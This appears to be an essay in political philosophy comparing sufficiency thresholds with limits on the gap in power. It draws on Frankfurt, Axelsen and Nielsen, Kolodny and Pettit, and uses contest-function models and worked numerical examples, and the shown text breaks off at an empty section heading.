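# Enough power or a smaller gap: sufficiency thresholds and equality limits for the distribution of power

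## What a floor on power is, and what a limit on the gap is

Sufficientarianism is the view that justice requires everyone to have enough, and that inequality above that level matters less or not at all. Its defenders have developed it mostly for money, welfare and basic capabilities. Power is harder to treat this way, because one person's ability to get things done often conflicts with another's. A theory of enough power would set a floor, a minimum of power, security or voice that a society guarantees to everyone. The main alternative is a gap limit, which restricts how much more power the strongest may have than the weakest.

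A society can meet a floor on power and still exceed a limit on the gap. In one imaginary world, each resident of a country has ten units of the means by which people protect themselves and get a hearing: legal help, information, free time and money for a campaign. In a second world, most residents have twenty units, crime is lower and officials answer more letters, but the members of one small group have gone from ten units each to ten thousand. Nobody has fewer units than before. If ten units were already enough, a sufficientarian has no obvious complaint about the second world. An advocate of gap limits does, because the ratio between strongest and weakest has gone from 1 to 500. Who is right depends on what the units let people do, and on whether twenty units still let them do it when somebody else has ten thousand.

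### Frankfurt's doctrine, and why he stated it for money

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote the classic statement of the modern view in a 1987 article, "Equality as a Moral Ideal". Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, quotes its central line, on which inequality is "of no moral consequence" once nobody has too little. Frankfurt restated the doctrine in a short 2015 book, *On Inequality*, replacing that phrase with "no special or deliberate concern". He also added an opening in which he complains that many Americans have too little while others have far too much, and calls for reducing both poverty and excessive affluence.

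Frankfurt applied the doctrine to money and argued that economic equality is the wrong goal. He thought that how much money a person needs depends on their own ambitions and circumstances, and that people who set their target by their neighbours' income become alienated from what they themselves care about. He also argued that people who feel economic inequality is wrong are really disturbed that the poor have too little. His evidence was that hardly anyone minds the gap between the well-to-do and the extremely rich.

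An example supports Frankfurt's view. Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. If they share it equally, each gets four units and everyone dies, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt also used the idea of a threshold against the economist Abba Lerner, who had argued that equal incomes maximise total satisfaction because each extra dollar brings less satisfaction than the last. Frankfurt replied that an extra dollar doesn't always bring less, since the dollar that completes a long period of saving may bring more satisfaction than all the dollars before it.

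Harry Frankfurt held that a person has enough money when he is content with what he has, or could reasonably be, because more would not make him significantly less unhappy. "Enough" in this sense does not mean subsistence.

Little of this carries over to power without further argument. Someone who wants to win a lawsuit, or to stop an official from ignoring her, cannot work out what she needs from her own ambitions. Frankfurt saw that this difficulty arises even for money. He wrote that large holdings can bring exceptional power or competitive advantage, so a person who has to compete cannot sensibly calculate how much is enough without considering what the competitors are likely to have. He does not develop the point and returns to the harm that comparing incomes does.

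He made a similar allowance for politics. The rich may use their advantage to seek improper influence over elections and regulators, and he wanted legislation to protect those processes. According to the review of *On Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankfurt did not oppose policies to reduce inequality and claimed no political implications for his argument, which was only that equality has no value for its own sake. He can therefore accept a limit on the gap wherever the gap does damage. With money, he could treat such cases as exceptions, but much power is held in competition with others, so with power the exceptions could cover most cases.

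### Three theses about enough

In 2007 the philosopher Paula Casal distinguished two claims in the doctrine, and Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, takes up her distinction. The positive thesis is that it matters a great deal that everyone lives above some minimum level, "free from deprivation". The negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements, such as equality, are irrelevant once people are above that level. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, finds both theses in Frankfurt and reports the standard objection to the negative one, which is that as long as everyone has enough, it overlooks large advantages that some people owe only to the family they were born into, or to racial or religious discrimination.

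Shields proposed replacing the negative thesis with the shift thesis, on which our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough. Those reasons may weaken faster above the threshold or be of a different kind, but they need not disappear. Timmer drops the negative thesis from the definition altogether. For him, a view is sufficientarian if it gives benefits below some threshold priority over benefits above it, on a single scale and for reasons that are not merely instrumental. A sufficientarian view can then include a principle of equality for distributing benefits above the threshold.

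The choice of thesis matters for the second world, in which one group has ten thousand units. Someone who holds only the positive thesis checks whether everyone is above the threshold, and may still object to the gap on other grounds. Adding the negative thesis rules out that objection. Under the shift thesis, the gap can still count, but for less than a shortfall would. Defenders have since repaired the threshold in several ways. But all these positions assume that one can tell who is above it, and if the threshold depends on what others hold, a person can fall below it without losing any units.

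### Floors, relative thresholds, ceilings and equality

The political theorist Adrian Blau classifies rules of distribution by their logical form, which helps here because "enough" can refer to different kinds of rule. Enough schooling for a job might mean being able to read and write, or it might mean not being far behind the other applicants. An applicant who can read and write always meets the first standard, but can fail the second if the others studied longer. Blau uses "sufficiency" only for absolute standards, like the first. The table lists his forms and the gap limit.

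| Rule | What it requires | If only the strongest party's holding rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Everyone has at least a fixed amount | The rule still holds |
| Relative threshold | Everyone has at least some fraction of the average, or of the largest holding | The weakest may now fall short, having lost nothing |
| Ceiling | Nobody has more than a fixed amount | The rule fails if the new holding passes that amount |
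| Gap limit | The largest holding exceeds the smallest by no more than a set ratio or difference | The rule fails once the gap passes the limit |
| Strict equality | Everyone has the same amount | The rule fails |

Guaranteeing everyone at least a third of the largest holding permits exactly the same distributions as limiting the gap to three to one. But a government can meet the guarantee by raising the weakest, while the limit suggests holding back the strongest. A floor of 10 combined with a ceiling of 30 also keeps the ratio within three to one.

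A threshold tied to the average does much less to limit the gap. In a country of a million people, a rule that everyone must have at least half the average allows one person to have about a million times as much as each of the others, because even that fortune only raises the average to about twice what each of them has. A rule meant to limit one very strong party has to refer to that party.

Equality has its own defect, since a society is equal even when everyone has the same tiny amount, or nothing. Egalitarians therefore have a use for floors too, as Blau points out. Theorists have long combined the forms. Rousseau's *Social Contract* gives each citizen one vote, which is equality. It sets a floor and a ceiling by holding that no citizen should be so poor or so rich that the desire or possession of luxury corrupts him. It also limits the gap by holding that nobody should be so much richer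 than another that he can buy him.

### Power over outcomes, power over people, and security

A floor on power also has to specify what it sets a minimum for. Power over outcomes is the ability to bring about a result, such as irrigating a field or curing an infection. Power over other people is the ability to change what they do or what happens to them, as an employer can by threatening dismissal. Security is protection against other people's power, so that they cannot do certain things to a person, or cannot do them without suffering serious consequences.

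Power over outcomes, power over other people and security from other people can move in opposite directions. If every farm in a valley gets a better pump, everyone gains power over outcomes and nobody needs to lose anything. If two neighbours each acquire the means to burn down the other's barn, both gain power over another person and both lose security. Voice in collective decisions is power over an outcome, but other people are trying to settle that outcome differently. A claim that everyone's security has risen must therefore specify whom they are secure against. The residents of the second world are safer from one another, but the fall in crime is not evidence of whether they are safer from the group with ten thousand units.

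### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth*, drew attention to goods that growth cannot give to everyone. He used the image of a crowd standing on tiptoe, where nobody ends up with a better view. Philosophers now use the definition from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift. The abstract of their paper, which Brighouse posted on a weblog (Harry 2004, *More on Positional Goods*), defines a positional good as one whose absolute value to its holder depends on the holder's place in the distribution. A master's degree is worth more on the job market when the other applicants have bachelor's degrees than when they have doctorates.

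In such a case, a person's relative standing on one scale (qualifications) fixes her absolute standing on another (prospects of a job). So someone who believes in absolute floors cannot ignore comparisons, because guaranteeing a minimum of prospects may require a minimum of qualifications relative to other people's. The philosopher Devon Cass describes the resulting argument that people who care only about sufficiency, or only about giving priority to the worse off, have reason to favour an equal or not too unequal distribution of positional goods. In *Priority and Position*, Christopher Freiman quotes Brighouse and Swift's conclusion that increasing the total supply of such goods cannot help those with less, because the only way to give more to some is to give less to others.

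That conclusion holds for goods that are entirely positional. Most are only partly positional; people also learn something by earning a degree, for example. Blau accepts that political resources are partly positional but denies that having fewer of them than someone else always leaves a person with too little. To determine how much a gap reduces the value of a floor, we need an account of how it does so.

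### How a rival's resources enter: the contest formula

Economists have a simple model of such a mechanism. A contest function gives each side's probability of winning from what the sides put in, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, who survey the theoretical foundations of these functions, list tournaments, lobbying for privileges, armed conflict and sport among their uses. In the most common version, the ratio or "Tullock" form, one side's chance of prevailing is

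p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

where x is that side's resources, y is the rival's, and r measures how decisive an advantage is. If r is 0, resources make no difference and each side has an even chance. As r grows, a small lead comes closer to guaranteeing victory. Dividing top and bottom by x^r gives p = 1 / (1 + (y/x)^r), so only the ratio of the two holdings matters. Doubling both leaves the chances where they were.

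The next table shows what happens to a person with a floor of 10 as the rival's holding grows. The last row gives how much the person would need, as a share of the rival's holding, to keep a 25% chance.

| Rival's holding | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Share needed for a 25% chance | one ninth | one third | 58% |

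With r = 1, an unchanged floor of 10 gives a person an even chance against an equal, 9% against a rival with 100 and 1% against one with 1,000. Solving the formula for x gives the share in the last row of the table. To have a chance of at least q, a person needs x to be at least (q / (1 − q))^(1/r) times y, which for q = 0.25 and r = 1 is a third of y. An absolute floor on the chance of prevailing therefore requires a minimum level of resources relative to the rival's. In the first of the two worlds, the formula with r = 1 gives a resident in a dispute with a member of the favoured group an even chance. In the second, the resident has twice the resources but only a 0.2% chance.

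Another version of the model uses the difference between the two holdings instead of their ratio. The chance is then p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))), where k sets how much each unit of difference counts. To keep p at 25% or more, y − x can be at most about 1.1/k. Whether a gap limit should cap the ratio or the difference depends on which version fits the contest.

These percentages are illustrations and do not estimate anyone's chances in a real dispute. The formula also assumes that one party faces one rival and that both commit everything they have, but real people have allies. A hundred people who pool floors of 10 can match a rival with 1,000, if they can organise and agree on what they want. The rules of the contest can also change r. A chairman who gives every speaker ten minutes stops the richer speaker from buying more time, which makes money less decisive without taking any away. In the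 table, a fall in r from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance against a rival with 1,000 from 1% to 9%. A society that wants to preserve the value of a floor can therefore raise it, restrain the strongest party, or change the rules of the contest.

### The test for a floor

Food is different, because what a meal does for a hungry person depends on the meal and that person's body, not on what anyone else eats. In Frankfurt's medical example, five units keep a patient alive whether another patient has five or five thousand. Other people's wealth can still push up the price of food, which would reduce what a floor set in cash can buy but would not affect a floor of delivered meals in the same way.

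Whether a fixed floor on power can remain sufficient as the gap grows depends on whether the stronger party's capability affects the value of what the floor guarantees. If it doesn't, an absolute minimum can remain sufficient however large the gap becomes, and a limit on the gap needs some other justification, such as the relational egalitarian's concern that people should relate as equals. If it does, the minimum has to rise with the strongest party's power, or something has to restrain that party or reduce its advantage.

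For security, the answer can change suddenly. A ten-metre wall protects a town equally well against three-metre and nine-metre ladders, so while ladders stay that short, an observer would conclude that the attackers' equipment makes no difference. An eleven-metre ladder ends the protection even though the wall is unchanged. To apply the test to this kind of floor, one has to know how strong the other side is now and how strong it would have to be for the protection to fail.

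## How defenders of "enough" set the threshold

A rule that everyone must have enough gives no guidance until someone says how much is enough. Defenders of sufficientarianism have tied the threshold to a person's own contentment, an onlooker's compassion, the conditions of freedom and the absence of serious pressure on a person's life. Nearly all of them had welfare, resources or capabilities (what a person is really able to do or be) in mind, so their standards need some adapting before they can show how much security or voice is enough.

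### Contentment and compassion

Frankfurt's standard for having enough money was contentment. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, describes it as a non-comparative standard that may differ from one person to the next. Applied to political voice, it would give people very different amounts. A villager with no interest in local politics might have enough with a vote he never casts, while a neighbour who wants to stop a road through her orchard might need a lawyer, a petition and a hearing with the council.

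Contentment also adapts to circumstances. New Rambler Review's *Why Equality Matters* points out that people sometimes settle for less because they think it is all they can get or deserve, which lowers what counts as enough for them. This is a more serious problem for power than for money, because those who hold power over others often gain when those others expect little. A tenant whose landlord never answers letters may stop wanting answers, and by this standard he would then have enough voice.

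The second half of Frankfurt's definition helps here because it mentions what a person could reasonably be content with. Timmer builds two kinds of sufficientarianism on the two halves. "Natural" sufficientarianism looks for a factual threshold, such as the amount at which a person is actually content. "Political" sufficientarianism sets the threshold by what people owe to each other. The tenant's resignation settles whether the tenant has enough in the natural sense, but not in the political sense. The political question requires an account of what tenants may demand from landlords, which can't be derived from their contentment.

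The philosopher Roger Crisp puts the threshold at the point where compassion stops. As Knight reports, Crisp gives absolute priority to people below that point, provided the benefit to them is not trivial, and no priority to anyone above it. He argues for this with a case set in Beverly Hills, where someone can give fine wine either to ten rich people or to 10,000 super-rich people, and each recipient would gain two units of benefit. Some views that favour the worse off imply that the ten should get the wine, which Crisp finds absurd.

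A compassionate onlooker would want everyone to have protection from assault, false arrest and eviction without cause, and some way to get a grievance heard. She would feel little for a millionaire whose candidate lost to a billionaire's. But the Beverly Hills case changes if the good is access to officials instead of wine. The rich lose nothing when the super-rich drink wine, but if the super-rich spend hours with the minister who is drafting a planning law, that law may go against the rich and everyone else in town.

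Crisp could reply that compassion applies again once someone is badly off as a result. For security, that may be too late, because Crisp ties compassion to a lack of something. If a resident's neighbour has become strong enough to evict her but has not yet tried, she still has her house, so compassion would not yet apply.

### More than one line on the same scale

*Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (Nielsen, 2017) describes a dilemma for anyone who sets a single threshold. A high threshold, such as contentment, puts mild dissatisfaction in the same category as hunger. A low threshold, such as basic needs, makes the difference between the super-rich and people who barely meet their needs irrelevant to justice.

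Some sufficientarians set several thresholds. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, calls these views "vertical" because they divide one scale into three or more ranges. Yitzhak Benbaji gives people more or less priority depending on their range, but gives no one absolute priority. Robert Huseby sets one threshold at basic needs and another at contentment, and gives everyone below the higher threshold absolute priority over everyone above it.

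For security, the lower line might be protection against killing and assault, and the upper line enough protection for a person to plan her life without worrying about her neighbours. For voice, the lower line might be the ability to lodge a complaint and get an answer, and the upper line a real part in decisions about her street. A government can use these lines to decide what to do first. By themselves, they do not deal with a growing rival, since they can stay fixed while the rival's holdings rise.

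Huseby takes some account of rivals. Knight quotes him as saying that it may be harder to be content if many others are much better off, which makes his view "moderately averse to inequalities". But on this view a gap matters only if it affects how content a person feels. A resident who does not know how far her neighbour's power has come to exceed her own remains content, although she is less secure.

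### A change in our reasons

Shields's shift thesis holds that our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough. *Reply to Critics* (Shields 2017) gives two explanations for this change, one of which is that some reasons are satiable, meaning they can be completely satisfied. For example, the reason to lift someone out of poverty is gone once she is out of poverty, though there may be other reasons to benefit her.

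A threshold can also arise where two insatiable reasons cross. In Shields's example, one reason gives every further unit a weight of 5, while another gives each unit less weight than the one before. If the declining reason starts at 10 and falls by one each time, it is heavier for the first five units. The two reasons weigh the same at the sixth unit, where the threshold lies, and the steady reason is heavier after that.

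Shields's own satiable reason concerns autonomy. People need enough of it to form their beliefs freely, though they may want more for other reasons, such as happiness. He accepts that this requires citizens to be well informed, able to give reasons for their views and inclined to discuss them with others. That is a demanding standard for education and public debate, but it guarantees very little influence, since a citizen could meet it in full and still lose every dispute with a stronger party. Shields leaves the exact level vague and thinks a moral principle can be both vague and true.

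Nielsen thinks Shields gives up too much in order to object to gaps above the threshold. If other reasons can outweigh the reason to bring people up to the threshold, sufficiency becomes one consideration among many, but if they cannot, Shields faces the objections he raised against stricter views. Shields replies that other reasons can outweigh it, because he does not believe that removing a tiny disadvantage could ever matter more than every other possible benefit.

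Both philosophers describe what happens when a person rises to the threshold. The shift thesis does not explain how she can drop below it without losing anything.

### Freedom from duress

David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen argue in *Freedom from Duress* (2015) that a person has enough when she is free from duress in every central area of human life. These areas include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedom. Duress here means significant pressure against succeeding in such an area, strong enough to impede any normal person in the same situation. The theory concerns opportunities, so a woman who could take part in politics but prefers to stay at home is not under duress.

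Axelsen and Nielsen argue that nobody has a claim of justice to opportunities outside the central areas. They imagine two countries with the same total welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has enough in each central area. In Squandaria, many people lack health, education or respect, but make up the lost welfare through excellent opportunities to count blades of grass. A theory based only on contentment has to rank the two countries equally, but Axelsen and Nielsen prefer Succeedia.

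Some defenders of "enough" set a separate threshold for each central area, so a surplus in one area cannot make up for a shortfall in another. They use this rule to answer an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which two people with "plenty" apply for a job and one faces discrimination because of his race or religion. If "plenty" is a single total, he still has enough afterwards, and a sufficientarian has no grounds to object. With separate thresholds, the discrimination puts his standing and self-respect under pressure, and his wealth does not offset that. By the same rule, a government could not compensate a resident for losing her vote by giving her a bodyguard.

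The theory accounts for relative deprivation through positional goods. Suppose that a resident's own resources stay the same while another person's grow. Her resources have fallen only in comparison with the other person's, but her influence over a decision has fallen in absolute terms, because it depends partly on what others bring to bear. If that loss would impede any normal person who tried to take part in politics, she is under duress and has less than enough. If only an equal or nearly equal share would remove that pressure, Axelsen and Nielsen support such a share. They apply the same reasoning to a society that gives aristocrats two votes and everyone else one. In their view, the injustice is that some people are left with less than enough, not that the shares are unequal.

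Defenders of "enough" think a decent level of health, food and housing is sufficient however much others have, unless the gap affects a positional area, where the value of a person's share depends on what others have. A rich man's mansion does no injustice to people in decent flats, but his wealth may do so if it buys him political influence. For areas with both positional and non-positional aspects, they suggest a mixed rule that avoids large inequalities.

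Axelsen and Nielsen list security with food and housing, and think it is a stretch to claim that people need equal levels of it. That is plausible for protection against fire or ordinary burglary, but doubtful for protection against a particular stronger party, because the same locks and the same lawyer may protect a person less as that party grows stronger. Security against other people seems to fit their mixed category better.

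### A neighbour whose means double each year

Suppose a woman has 20 units of the means to protect her land, such as savings, legal help and friends who will testify for her. Her neighbour also has 20 units, wants part of the land, and doubles his means every year. The table compares four kinds of threshold for her security, all with invented numbers:

- The fixed threshold is 15 units.
- The multiple threshold has a line for basic needs at 10 units and a line for contentment at 25.
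- The relative threshold is a third of the neighbour's means.
- The duress threshold depends on what protects her, so it has two columns. In an open contest, her chance of keeping the land follows the ratio formula with r = 1, and a chance below 10% counts as duress. In the last column, the police protect her against anyone with up to 500 units.

| Year | Neighbour's means | Fixed | Multiple | Relative (units she needs) | Duress, open contest (her chance) | Duress, with police |
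|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Enough | Above 10, below 25 | Enough (7) | Free (50%) | Free |
| 1 | 40 | Enough | Above 10, below 25 | Enough (13) | Free (33%) | Free |
| 2 | 80 | Enough | Above 10, below 25 | Too little (27) | Free (20%) | Free |
| 3 | 160 | Enough | Above 10, below 25 | Too little (53) | Free (11%) | Free |
| 4 | 320 | Enough | Above 10, below 25 | Too little (107) | Under duress (6%) | Free |
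| 5 | 640 | Enough | Above 10, below 25 | Too little (213) | Under duress (3%) | Under duress |

Under the fixed threshold, she has enough even in year 5, when she would have a 3% chance of winning an open contest. Under the multiple threshold, she has less than she could be content with, but this is already true in year 0, when she and her neighbour are evenly matched. Neither result changes as he gains power. Under the relative threshold, the result does change, but she counts as having too little from year 2, even if the police can protect her until year 4.

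The duress threshold gives the most sensible answers, because it depends on how the neighbour's means affect her. It is also the hardest to apply, because it is unclear how low her chance of winning must be to count as "significant pressure". In an open contest, she needs one ninth of the neighbour's means to have a 10% chance, so the duress threshold is also a relative threshold, only a more lenient one. Someone who thought a chance below 25% was already significant pressure would set the threshold at exactly one third.

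Keeping her free from duress can require a gap limit, a ceiling or stronger police, depending on the source of her insecurity. In an open contest, she would need about 2,280 units by year 10 to keep a 10% chance against the neighbour's 20,480. A government that tried to keep her secure by raising her means would have to double them every year, whereas a gap limit of nine to one would hold the neighbour to 180 units while she has 20. If the police protect her, doubling their capacity to 1,000 units gains only one year, while a ceiling of 500 units on the neighbour would keep her secure permanently.

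### Does this concede the egalitarian's point?

Axelsen and Nielsen expect critics to call their theory "an egalitarian wolf in sufficientarian sheep's clothing". They reply that the two views look alike only because the present world is so unjust that both call for helping the worst off. They argue that the differences would be easier to see in a more just world.

If the police protect the woman in the example, a strict egalitarian objects to the gap in year 1, but a duress theorist doesn't object until year 5. If everyone in a country can expect to live to 55, they are equal in that respect, but Axelsen and Nielsen would say they are under duress. Axelsen and Nielsen would also accept wealth gaps of any size if a society could prevent wealth from affecting politics, status and the other central areas.

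However, they concede that in positional areas people can have sufficient prospects only when others are not significantly better off. Because a large part of power is positional, this is in practice a limit on many gaps in power. They justify the limit by the harm that a gap does to the weaker person's prospects, so an egalitarian who thinks that gaps are wrong in themselves still disagrees with them. An egalitarian who objects to gaps because of their effects can dispute little except how bad the effects must be before anyone has a claim.

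The theory may also be too easy to defend. Whenever a critic describes an unjust inequality between people who have enough, a defender can answer that one of them must be under duress and so doesn't have enough. Axelsen and Nielsen come close to this when they suggest that unjust inequalities will arguably not appear once people are free from duress in positional areas. To avoid making this true by definition, they need a way to identify duress without first deciding whether the inequality is unjust. Their comparison with any normal person can do this if they apply it to evidence about whether people with less power still win cases, get replies from officials and stand for office. Sometimes the evidence will show that they do, and the theory then permits the gap.

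### Indifference above the threshold

Casal, quoted by Timmer, illustrates the standard objection to the negative thesis with a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. The hospital receives a huge donation of visitors' rooms, delicious meals and films, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. This seems unfair, though nobody lacks anything they need.

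The appeal to positional goods does not fully answer her. Knight observes that it would do so only if every inequality above the threshold were also a shortfall, which Axelsen and Nielsen do not claim. Missing a film does not put a patient under duress, so on their theory the patients who miss it have no complaint of distributive justice. If the few who see it also gained a say over who receives treatment next, the others might well have a complaint. The objection is therefore weaker when applied to power than to luxuries.

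Nielsen also replies with what he calls the "illusion of numbers". Critics compare people at level 5, where they have enough, with people at level 1,000. If level 5 already includes good health, decent housing and an autonomous life, he says, it is meaningless to speak of having two hundred times as much. Shields answers that under the negative thesis no inequality above the threshold is objectionable, however large, so doubting that such inequalities are possible does not defend the thesis. Nielsen's reply is even weaker for power, because one party can have two hundred times as many lawyers, soldiers or hours of airtime as another.

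### Is the line arbitrary?

Other critics doubt that anyone can justify one threshold over a slightly higher or lower one. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that meaningful agency comes in degrees, with no single level at which claims of justice begin. Timmer lists Huseby among the sufficientarians who reply that some thresholds mark a real change in a person's life. For Huseby, that change is becoming content. He also sets a lower threshold at basic needs, which limits the harm of misplacing the higher one, because that mistake would not change who lacks basic needs.

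Timmer adds that the two sides of a blurred boundary still differ, as day and night do even though nobody can name the moment when one becomes the other. After the tsunami of December 2004, nobody needed an exact threshold to see that many survivors lacked food, housing and healthcare. For doubtful cases, he suggests treating people as if they were below the threshold, or putting the burden of proof on whoever says they are above it.

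He also proposes that a society can choose a level through a fair democratic procedure, and that the procedure makes the level legitimate even if a slightly different one would have done as well. This works for healthcare or housing but is awkward for voice, because the procedure is fair only if the participants already have enough say in it. A society therefore has to settle at least part of the minimum for voice before it can vote on the rest.

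### Can enough be too much?

Knight makes the opposite objection, that sufficientarians who give absolute priority to the threshold demand too much on behalf of people just below it. With the threshold at 100 units, they must prefer a world where two people have 100 each to one where the first has 200 and the second 99, although the first person loses 100 units so that the second can gain one. They must say the same if ten people, or billions, would each lose 100 units. They must also disregard responsibility, even if the person at 99 deliberately burned down his own house. Separate thresholds for each area of life make such cases more common, because a small shortfall in any area can trigger the same demand.

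Knight recommends a weighted view, on which sufficiency counts for more than other benefits but not infinitely more. The weight then needs a justification. If units below the threshold count 101 times as much as units above it, the equal world still scores higher, with 20,200 points to 20,199. The unequal world scores higher only if the weight is below 100.

The objection matters for gap limits. Suppose the neighbour in the earlier example owes his growing wealth to a medicine that helps thousands of people. Under absolute priority, a government would have to stop his wealth from growing if that raised one woman's chance of keeping her land from 9% to 10%, however much the patients lost. A defender of freedom from duress who finds this unacceptable has to give the woman's security a finite weight.

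Knight compares a world where A and B each have 200 units and C has 99 with a world where A has 300 and B and C each have 100. Absolute priority favours the second world because C reaches the threshold there, even though B has half as much. Knight's units can stand for whatever good a sufficientarian distributes, whether welfare, resources or capabilities. If they are means of power used in a contest with r = 1, C's chance against A is 33% in the first world and 25% in the second. A sufficientarian who sets the threshold by C's chance against A rather than by C's resources has no reason to prefer the second world.

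## Why relational egalitarians want to limit the gap

Under most standards of "enough," a gap in power matters only once it deprives the weaker person of something, such as her land or her influence. Relational egalitarians object sooner, because they hold that justice requires people to relate as equals, without hierarchy or domination. They care about unequal shares mainly because of how they affect relationships.

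The best-known statement of the view is "What Is the Point of Equality?", a 1999 article by the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. She argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and build a society whose members relate as equals, instead of compensating people for bad luck. In later work she distinguished three kinds of oppressive hierarchy. In a hierarchy of command, some people give orders that others must obey. In a hierarchy of esteem, some receive honour and others contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give more weight to some people's interests than to others'. Her standard for shares is that everyone have the capabilities to function as an equal citizen. Christian Schemmel goes further and argues that people who relate as equals should start from a presumption of equal shares, so that anyone who wants more has to justify it.

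### Well supplied and still inferior

A valet can have enough of most things, including a good salary, a warm room and a doctor on call, while his employer decides how he lives. He may, for example, need his employer's permission to marry.

In a passage quoted in Bengtson and Nielsen's *Relational Justice*, Samuel Scheffler says that two people relate as equals when each normally lets the other's strong interests count as much as his own in their joint decisions. A husband whose interests always prevail fails this test, however generous an allowance he gives his wife. Scheffler applies a version of the test to whole societies and to money between friends. If a rich man keeps choosing restaurants that his friend can't afford and paying for both, the friend has no say in where they eat, although he eats well.

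Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) gives a fuller account of what makes one person another's inferior. Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) sorts Kolodny's cases into three groups: one person has power over another, has more power than the other over third parties, or receives more regard than the other for no good reason.

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, uses hitchhikers to illustrate greater power over third parties. Drivers stop for white hitchhikers but never for black ones. No driver interferes with anyone's choice by driving past, yet white hitchhikers can get strangers to give them rides and black hitchhikers can't. His example of unequal regard is a law that announces harsher punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on black people. Both punishments deter equally well, so everyone is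 equally safe. A sufficientarian who looks only at security therefore finds no shortfall, even though the law ranks white people above black people.

As Pettit reports, Kolodny thinks an asymmetry of power is less bad, or not bad at all, when certain factors "temper" it. The asymmetry may be brief, confined to a few matters or easy to escape. It may also operate under egalitarian rules, or the two people may otherwise be equals. A driving examiner, for example, has power over a candidate for only forty minutes. A government can therefore make some gaps acceptable without narrowing them, for instance by making it easier to change employers.

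There is also evidence that low rank harms people who are far from poor. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms* (Deveaux 2017) describes the Whitehall studies, the first of which began in 1967 and covered over 18,000 British civil servants. Heart disease was three times as common among men in the lower grades as among men in the top grade, although all of them earned well above the poverty line. Smoking, obesity and similar factors accounted for only about a third of the variation in deaths from heart disease. The researchers attributed the difference to chronic stress and a weaker sense of control.

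A sufficientarian can reply that the junior staff had too little control over their work, and that guaranteeing them enough would fix this without narrowing any gap. Deveaux answers that low control is such a regular feature of income inequality in capitalist countries that separating the two is misleading. But the Whitehall researchers compared ranks within one hierarchy, so their results do not show whether the junior staff would have been healthier in a flatter one.

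### The kindly master and the eyeball test

Philosophers who call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic, define domination as being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still dominated, because he can act only with his master's permission. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, add the nineteenth-century wife whose husband could legally restrain her but chose not to. She was better off than the wife of a cruel man, but in their view she was dominated in the same sense.

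Interference here includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it or credibly threatening to do any of these. Republicans worry most about interference with the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, taking a job and associating with others. No law can protect these liberties completely, so republicans need to say how much protection is enough. They use what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which people pass when they can look one another in the eye without having good reason to be afraid or deferential because of the other's power to interfere.

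The test sets a threshold short of complete insulation, because trivial penalties give nobody a good reason for fear, and the prospect of public disgrace may be enough to restrain a rich man. But whether someone meets the threshold depends on how much power others have relative to her. Suppose a tenant's lease gives her six months' notice. If her landlord owns one flat, she can tell him what she thinks of him and look for another home. If he buys every flat in town, she fails the test even though her rights are the same, because the lease protects her much less when she has nowhere else to go.

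Pettit requires the protection to be equal as well as adequate, and quotes Cicero's remark that liberty which is not equal throughout is not liberty at all. People can be equally protected while holding very different amounts of money. The eyeball test thus resembles freedom from duress, since both standards shift with the strength of the other party. They differ over the kindly master who never puts any pressure on his slave. A duress theorist has to look for some other shortfall, while a republican objects to the master's power itself.

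### From the kindly master to a limit on the gap

The kindly master suggests an argument for gap limits:

1. A floor that a stronger party can withdraw at will is only a favour.
2. If the gap is large enough, the stronger party can withdraw any floor.
3. So only a limit on the gap protects people.

The first premise is almost true by definition, because nobody can guarantee something that somebody else may take away. The disagreement is about whether it is bad to depend on a reliable favour. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, notes that "She will not interfere, but she could" suggests the republican's conclusion, while "She could interfere, but she will not" suggests the opposite.

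Kolodny thinks the slave's real complaint is that he is his master's inferior. Pettit tests this with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald wishes Nora well and even regrets his legal power over her, then on Kolodny's account he may no longer subordinate her, although the law still lets him control her life. On either view, Nora has reason to care about that law when she plans her future, because Torvald could change his mind. At least a modest version of the first premise therefore survives: a floor that a stronger party can withdraw is worth less than a secure one, and the difference grows with uncertainty about what that party will want.

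Pettit adds that having the power to interfere counts as domination, but the chance of acquiring it later does not. A neighbour whose means double every year does not dominate the woman next door until he is able to take her land. Before then, she should worry in proportion to how likely he is to gain that power. But waiting until he has it to limit his power may be a mistake, since he could then resist any limit.

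The second premise is too broad, because some floors can't be taken away once they are provided. A landlord can't withdraw a vaccination, however rich he is. Floors such as police protection, a salary or access to an AI system that its owner can revoke are easier to take away, because they depend on other people's continued cooperation. Even with these floors, the weaker person's own holdings may not matter much. In the earlier example of the two neighbours, a man with 600 units can get past the police whether the woman has 20 units or 40. The gap that matters is between the strongest party and whoever guarantees the floor.

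The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because a society can also strengthen the guarantor or change what the stronger party may do. Pettit relies on family, employment and corporate law, on the freedom to divorce or strike, and on welfare payments that save people from having to accept a dominating employer. These measures restrict the use of power without limiting anyone's holdings. Whether republicans should also want a ceiling on wealth depends on whether the owners of very large fortunes can defeat these measures.

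### Does the size of the gap matter, or only who is ahead?

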